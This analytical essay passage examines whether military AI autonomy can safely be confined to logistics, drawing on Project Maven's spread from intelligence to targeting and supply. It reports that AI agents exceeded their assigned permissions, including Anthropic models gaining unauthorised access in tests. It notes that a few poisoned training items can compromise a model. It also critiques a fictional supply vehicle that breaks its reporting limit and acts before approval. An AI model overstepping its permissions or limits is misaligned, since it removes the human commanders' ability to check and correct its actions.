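How threatening a system seems could depend on the combined danger of all its functions or mainly on the most dangerous one. Suppose operators rate the danger of ordering parts at 1 out of 10, scheduling repairs at 1, driving trucks at 3 and firing a weapon at 9. If they add the ratings, a system that performs the three support functions would score 5, and adding the weapon would raise its score to 14. If they consider only the most dangerous function, the system would score 3 without the weapon and 9 with it. In that case, an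 army could add any number of clerical jobs without making the system seem more threatening. Neither the Corion experiments nor the nuclear ones can distinguish these possibilities, because they did not add functions one at a time.

People can also find a system more threatening when they trust it more. The British respondents took the automated nuclear threat seriously because they thought the machine would do as programmed. Finding that a system seems threatening therefore does not show that operators think it is unreliable.

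Combining functions removes the pauses between them, which is the best reason to expect the number of functions to affect urgency. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to move potential targets by hand through eight or nine systems. Maven now brings that work into one workflow. The old process was slow, but each transfer gave someone a chance to notice that a supposed barracks had a playground. Supply work could lose similar checks if one agent forecast demand, placed the order and dispatched the truck before an officer looked at any of it.

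An AI system that works faster does not necessarily make its operators feel hurried. They may feel less need to intervene if they trust the system, but may want to stop it at once if it frightens them. If a system took over every step, its operators might feel no urgency until after the missile had been launched.

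## Whether logistics is a safe and stable place to draw the line

Confining autonomous AI to logistics protects people only if supply mistakes rarely kill anyone and the AI stays in supply work. People have long made the first assumption. For example, Konaev, Chahal and colleagues called existing AI for supply and maintenance "relatively safe" in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (2020). But they also argued that people underrate these tools by treating them as a way to cut office costs, when they help determine whether a force is ready for combat. These judgments are in tension, because mistakes can do more harm in tasks that matter more in combat.

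### What AI does in military supply

Maintenance software combines engine temperatures, airframe stress, weather exposure and past repair logs to estimate when a part will fail, so mechanics can replace it before it breaks. The US Air Force's PANDA system works along these lines, and Wood and colleagues point to similar methods at civilian airlines.

Other software forecasts what units will need. In *Transforming Defense Logistics Planning*, the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which supplies the US armed forces, describes plans to use machine learning for this, modeled on commercial practice. Amazon has forecast demand with its own software for a decade and also uses software to plan delivery routes, as DLA notes elsewhere. US Indo-Pacific Command is working on a Joint Sustainment Decision Tool. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, described it to Congress in his *Written Statement for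 the Record* (2026) as a "decision layer for sustainment and risk".

Most AI in military logistics is decision support, because it makes forecasts and a person still places the orders. Driverless supply vehicles are closer to autonomy, and so is refuelling aircraft without human control, which Airbus has demonstrated.

There is much less published evidence of AI's results in supply than in targeting. Stanley told Congress in May 2026 that AI had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran and had cut the time needed to coordinate targeting from weeks to hours. He gave no comparable figure for parts, fuel or repairs. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that he said in September the department was "really good" at tactical uses but not at linking its supply chains. Faster targeting can still be inaccurate, as the strike on Minab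 showed. Still, there is little public evidence to support starting with logistics on the grounds that AI has already proved itself there.

### How a supply error reaches the front

Suppose a brigade fires 1,000 shells a day. Forecasting software, trained on data from a quiet winter, sends it 1,000 a day and keeps 5,000 in reserve. Then the enemy attacks and the brigade needs 3,000 a day. Its reserve shrinks by 2,000 a day and runs out after two and a half days. An officer spots the problem at the end of the first day and orders more, but the trucks take four days to arrive. For the last two and a half days of that wait, the brigade can fire only a third of what it needs.

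Nobody in this example chose to kill anyone. The officer corrected the forecast within a day, but this was too late because the shells still had to be delivered. Returning a wrong order doesn't make up for the days a unit spent without ammunition.

Sending too much is also risky. Walton College's *Predictive Logistics as a Strategic Imperative for Operational Advantage* explains, in a scenario set in 2035, that stock too far forward is exposed to attack and stock too far back arrives late. Good forecasts can make supply more fragile, because an army that trusts them can hold smaller reserves. This saves money but removes the slack that gives people time to fix mistakes. Collins, a US Army lieutenant, cites the pandemic and the war in Ukraine as evidence that "just-in-time" supply can fail under pressure, though she recommends better prediction as part of the remedy.

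Wood and colleagues warn that maintenance software may learn least about the worst failures, because a crash can destroy the data along with the aircraft. If 100 helicopter gearboxes failed, for example, 90 crews might land safely with their sensor records intact, while the other ten helicopters crashed and their records burned. Software could then predict all 90 recorded failures without any data on the warning signs before the ten fatal crashes.

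Maintenance can also depend on strategy. In a war of attrition, an army may decide to give some vehicles only basic repairs because it expects to lose them soon. Wood and colleagues doubt that software trained on normal schedules would handle such a change well. An officer would have to specify which vehicles the army was prepared to lose, which is a command decision even though it appears on a repair schedule.

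The enemy has a strong motive to make supply software fail, which weakens the claim that logistics is a less hostile environment than combat. The U.S. Army's *AI-Driven Sustainment in Contested Logistics* lists threats such as malware in supply databases, false GPS signals that misdirect convoys, and jammed communications between supply units. Language models add another risk, because an adversary can plant corrupted text on the public internet, where developers collect training data. Wood and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 poisoned items compromised a system.

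A build-up of supplies can also be mistaken for preparation for an attack. Suppose a neighbouring state puts the chance of an attack this month at 5 percent. It expects to see a large build-up of fuel before 90 percent of attacks, but also in 10 percent of quiet months. If it sees a build-up, it should raise its estimate to about 32 percent, even though the cause might be ordering software that bought early because prices were about to rise. If automatic ordering caused build-ups in 30 percent of quiet months, the estimate would rise only to about 14 percent. But the neighbour would have lost a useful warning sign, and it might keep more forces on alert to compensate.

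Supply errors can therefore kill, but usually only in combination with other events. In the ammunition example, the error would kill only if the enemy attacked that week and no nearby unit had shells to spare. A mistaken missile strike can kill without any such coincidence. The average supply error is probably much less harmful than the average targeting error, but a rule that treats all supply work alike won't account for the supply errors that are far more harmful than average.

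### A vehicle with a wounded soldier aboard

A support task can involve life-and-death choices without any use of force. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) describe a fictional battle in which a soldier needs urgent surgery and enemy air defences rule out an air rescue. The commander sends the soldier to a field hospital in a driverless ground vehicle.

The vehicle offers three routes. The fastest crosses open ground and could draw fire onto the rest of the unit. The best hidden is steep and slow, and might exhaust the vehicle's energy. The commander picks the third, a partly covered compromise, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to report with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time.

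Dry ground throws up dust, so the vehicle slows down, which adds 2 to 3 percent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour without waiting for an answer. The commander learns of the detour when the vehicle is partway along it, and approves.

On a one-hour drive, the commander's threshold would be three minutes and the detour just over four. The difference is small, but nobody could overrule the vehicle as it weighed the wounded soldier's need for surgery against the danger of being seen. A rule that allowed autonomy in all support work would permit this.

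Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as a success. They think meaningful human control requires people to supervise machines too closely, and they propose "meaningful human command" instead, in which a person sets the purpose and limits and the machine works out how to proceed. A good human driver might well have taken the same detour. However, the commander's approval would have come too late to stop a bad choice, and a fictional patient's safe arrival can't show how often a real vehicle would choose well. If the commander had added one instruction before departure, such as a limit of 10 percent whenever the link failed, the vehicle would never have had to relax a limit by itself.

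Soldiers can misunderstand even a harmless supply vehicle. Hepworth and colleagues imagine one that always stays close to the platoon sergeant. Soldiers could easily take this for loyalty and start treating the vehicle like a military dog, when the cause is a quirk in how its software weights familiar data. Their trust would then rest on a mistake about the machine, even if it carried supplies well.

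### How Maven reached the supply chain

The second assumption is that an AI system approved for one kind of work will be used only for that work. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the targeting software used against Iran, is the best-documented case of a military AI system spreading to new tasks.

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work founded Maven on 26 April 2017 with the memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017). Its first task was to help analysts process drone video in the campaign against Islamic State. The Department of Defense reported that year that the immediate focus was recognising 38 classes of objects. In the memo, Work also directed the team to take similar technology into other areas of intelligence once its early projects had succeeded. Some growth was therefore planned, but the memo mentions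 neither choosing weapons nor managing supplies.

Staff used Maven during the 2021 Kabul airlift and in 2022 to supply target coordinates to Ukraine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (August 2023) still described Maven as a way to detect, tag and trace objects or people. By 2026, a user could select a target, compare the available weapons and order the strike within the Maven Smart System, the programme's main software platform, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

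Maven's uses grew over time to include logistics. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a contract that initially covered five commands, including Transportation Command, which moves US forces and supplies around the world, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). By 2025 the command was using Maven to track events in the areas it serves, Defense Daily's *Maven Makes Its Way Into U.S. Transportation Command* (2025) reported. In September 2026 Stanley listed logistics, supply chains, readiness and budgeting among Maven's additional uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). The number of Maven users had doubled since January, to more than 100,000.

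This history is weaker evidence for the common fear that a supply tool will gradually turn into a weapon, because Maven moved in the other direction, from intelligence to targeting and then to supply. It also mostly advises people, so the number of uses has grown much faster than the number of tasks it performs alone. The more immediate concern is that supply staff and strike planners now share a platform, which makes a rule based on departments hard to apply.

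Senior officials also approved much of this growth openly. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", with a secure place in the budget, by the end of September. According to DefenseScoop, he wrote that this would ensure rigorous testing and clear accountability. More oversight may well follow, but it is unclear whether anyone reviews each added use separately.

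A reorganisation can remove a tool's limits. Wood and colleagues praise GAMECHANGER, the Pentagon's policy search tool, for its narrow use of a language model. It mostly finds documents and writes little text, so it is less likely to replace an exact legal term with a similar one that has a different legal meaning. ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon is now moving it onto GenAI.mil, the department's central platform for general AI tools. The search tool may stay the same, but its users will find it beside chatbots that will readily rewrite a regulation for them.

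Operators can also widen a system's job without asking anyone. Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the US Army War College, argue that people who can't keep up with a machine will improvise. They may approve recommendations in bundles or change the settings so that the software decides more by itself. Hill and Gerras are writing about high-intensity combat and offer no measurements, but supply officers could face the same temptation. If an officer has to approve every order above $10,000 and 400 are waiting, raising the threshold to $100,000 clears most of the queue but gives the same software far more authority.

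### One model for fuel and for strikes

Older military software could usually do only one job. A network trained to find tanks in drone video cannot forecast demand for fuel, but a large language model can help with both tasks because developers train it on a wide range of text and code.

A language model reads and writes text, while other programs supply its input and carry out its commands. If it is given stock levels and a connection to the ordering system, it can work as a supply agent. The same model can work as a targeting agent, without any internal change, if it is instead given a list of detected vehicles and a connection to the strike-planning system.

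According to CSIS, Maven already includes a tool that gives users interactive assistants and another that lets them build functions powered by language models without writing code. An army can now add functions without buying a new system, so it can't rely on slow procurement to confine AI to logistics.

The limit has to come from what each agent may read and change, and from what the supplier's contract allows. Limits on reading are the hardest to maintain, because supply and strike planning use much of the same information. Maven compares aircraft for a strike partly by how much fuel they need. Supply officers and strike planners also both have to know what munitions are in stock, and Stanley said the Iran war had shown the need for a clearer view of those stocks.

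The Pentagon evidently treats logistics data as closer to combat than to accounting. It is separating financial management and audit from a new War Data Platform for combat and intelligence, according to Stanley's testimony. The team behind the new platform has also set up two-way sharing of logistics and personnel data.

Limits on what an agent can change are easier to enforce. A strike-planning agent could see how many shells a depot holds but be unable to move them, and a supply agent could order shells but have no connection for sending targets to a gun crew. An engineer can test each limit by trying the forbidden command and checking that the system rejects it.

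Permissions can also fail. AI agents exceeded their assigned limits several times in 2026, including in tests where Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported. Permissions also do not remove flaws in the model itself. If poisoned data corrupted a model used for both supply and strike planning, both agents would share the fault, however carefully engineers had separated their connections. A contract adds another barrier only while both sides keep to it, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the Pentagon sought to remove such limits.

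### Sorting tasks by what a mistake would do

An army could avoid much of this trouble by sorting tasks according to their consequences. For each task, whichever department ran it, reviewers would ask how much harm a mistake could do before anyone noticed, and whether people could undo it. For example, software that counts lorries in old satellite images belongs to intelligence, but it could safely work alone if analysts checked the count before anyone acted on it.

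Applied to four logistics tasks, the test gives quite different answers.

| Task | Serious mistake | Can people undo it? | Reasonable autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering truck filters at a home base | Idle trucks and wasted money | Yes, by returning the parts | Orders alone, under a spending cap |
| Scheduling helicopter inspections | A part fails in flight | No | Adds inspections alone, but a mechanic approves any delay |
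| Dividing shells among units at the front | A unit runs out during an attack | Rarely in time | Recommends only |
| Driving a wounded soldier to hospital | The soldier dies, or the enemy finds the unit | Rarely, once the link fails | Drives alone, within limits that also cover a lost link |

Supporters of confinement have tasks like the filters in mind. Helicopter inspections are more dangerous to automate because a missed one can kill the crew. An unnecessary inspection only wastes a few hours, so the software can be allowed to add inspections but not to postpone them. It would still need a limit on how many it adds, since hundreds of needless inspections could ground the fleet.

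There is no equally safe way to err when allocating shells. When stocks are short, sending shells to one unit means withholding them from another, and an officer should decide who goes without. The wounded soldier's case is different because requiring human approval at every step could also kill, so the commander has to write those decisions into the orders before the vehicle leaves.

These answers depend on circumstances. Filters matter little at a home base but may be vital at a besieged one, where a wrong delivery takes up space on the last truck. Reviewers would therefore have to repeat the test when conditions changed. They would also need some independence, because an office that wants a tool has a reason to rate the tool's mistakes as minor.

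A second rule would address function creep by requiring fresh approval for each added function, based on evidence from that function. Reviewers would also have to consider combinations, because joining two functions can remove the officer who checked the work passing between them. Four functions make six pairs and ten make 45, so the reviewing grows quickly as a system takes on more functions.

By May 2026, GenAI.mil had deployed more than 60,000 AI agents, according to Stanley. Reviewing each for an hour would take about 60,000 hours, or a year's work for about 30 people. That is not much for an organisation with some three million potential users, though commanders may object that no one has time. Most agents that only search documents would need less than an hour, so reviewers could spend longer on those that can place orders, move vehicles or alter records.

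Sorting military functions by consequence would not satisfy people who object on principle to machines that kill. An autonomous strike on an isolated radar far from civilians might put fewer lives at risk by mistake than a bad allocation of shells. An army that shared the objection could forbid autonomous weapons and sort all other functions by consequence.

Operators would also have to know what the reviewers had approved, so that they did not expect too much of a system, as some staff reportedly did of Maven before the Minab strike. As Maven takes on supply and budgeting, someone who trusts its stock counts could come to trust its target lists too, which appear in the same interface. Maven could display what reviewers had approved it to do beside each function, along with how often it had been wrong in tests. A supply officer transferred to a targeting cell would then at least see that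 the two functions had different records.
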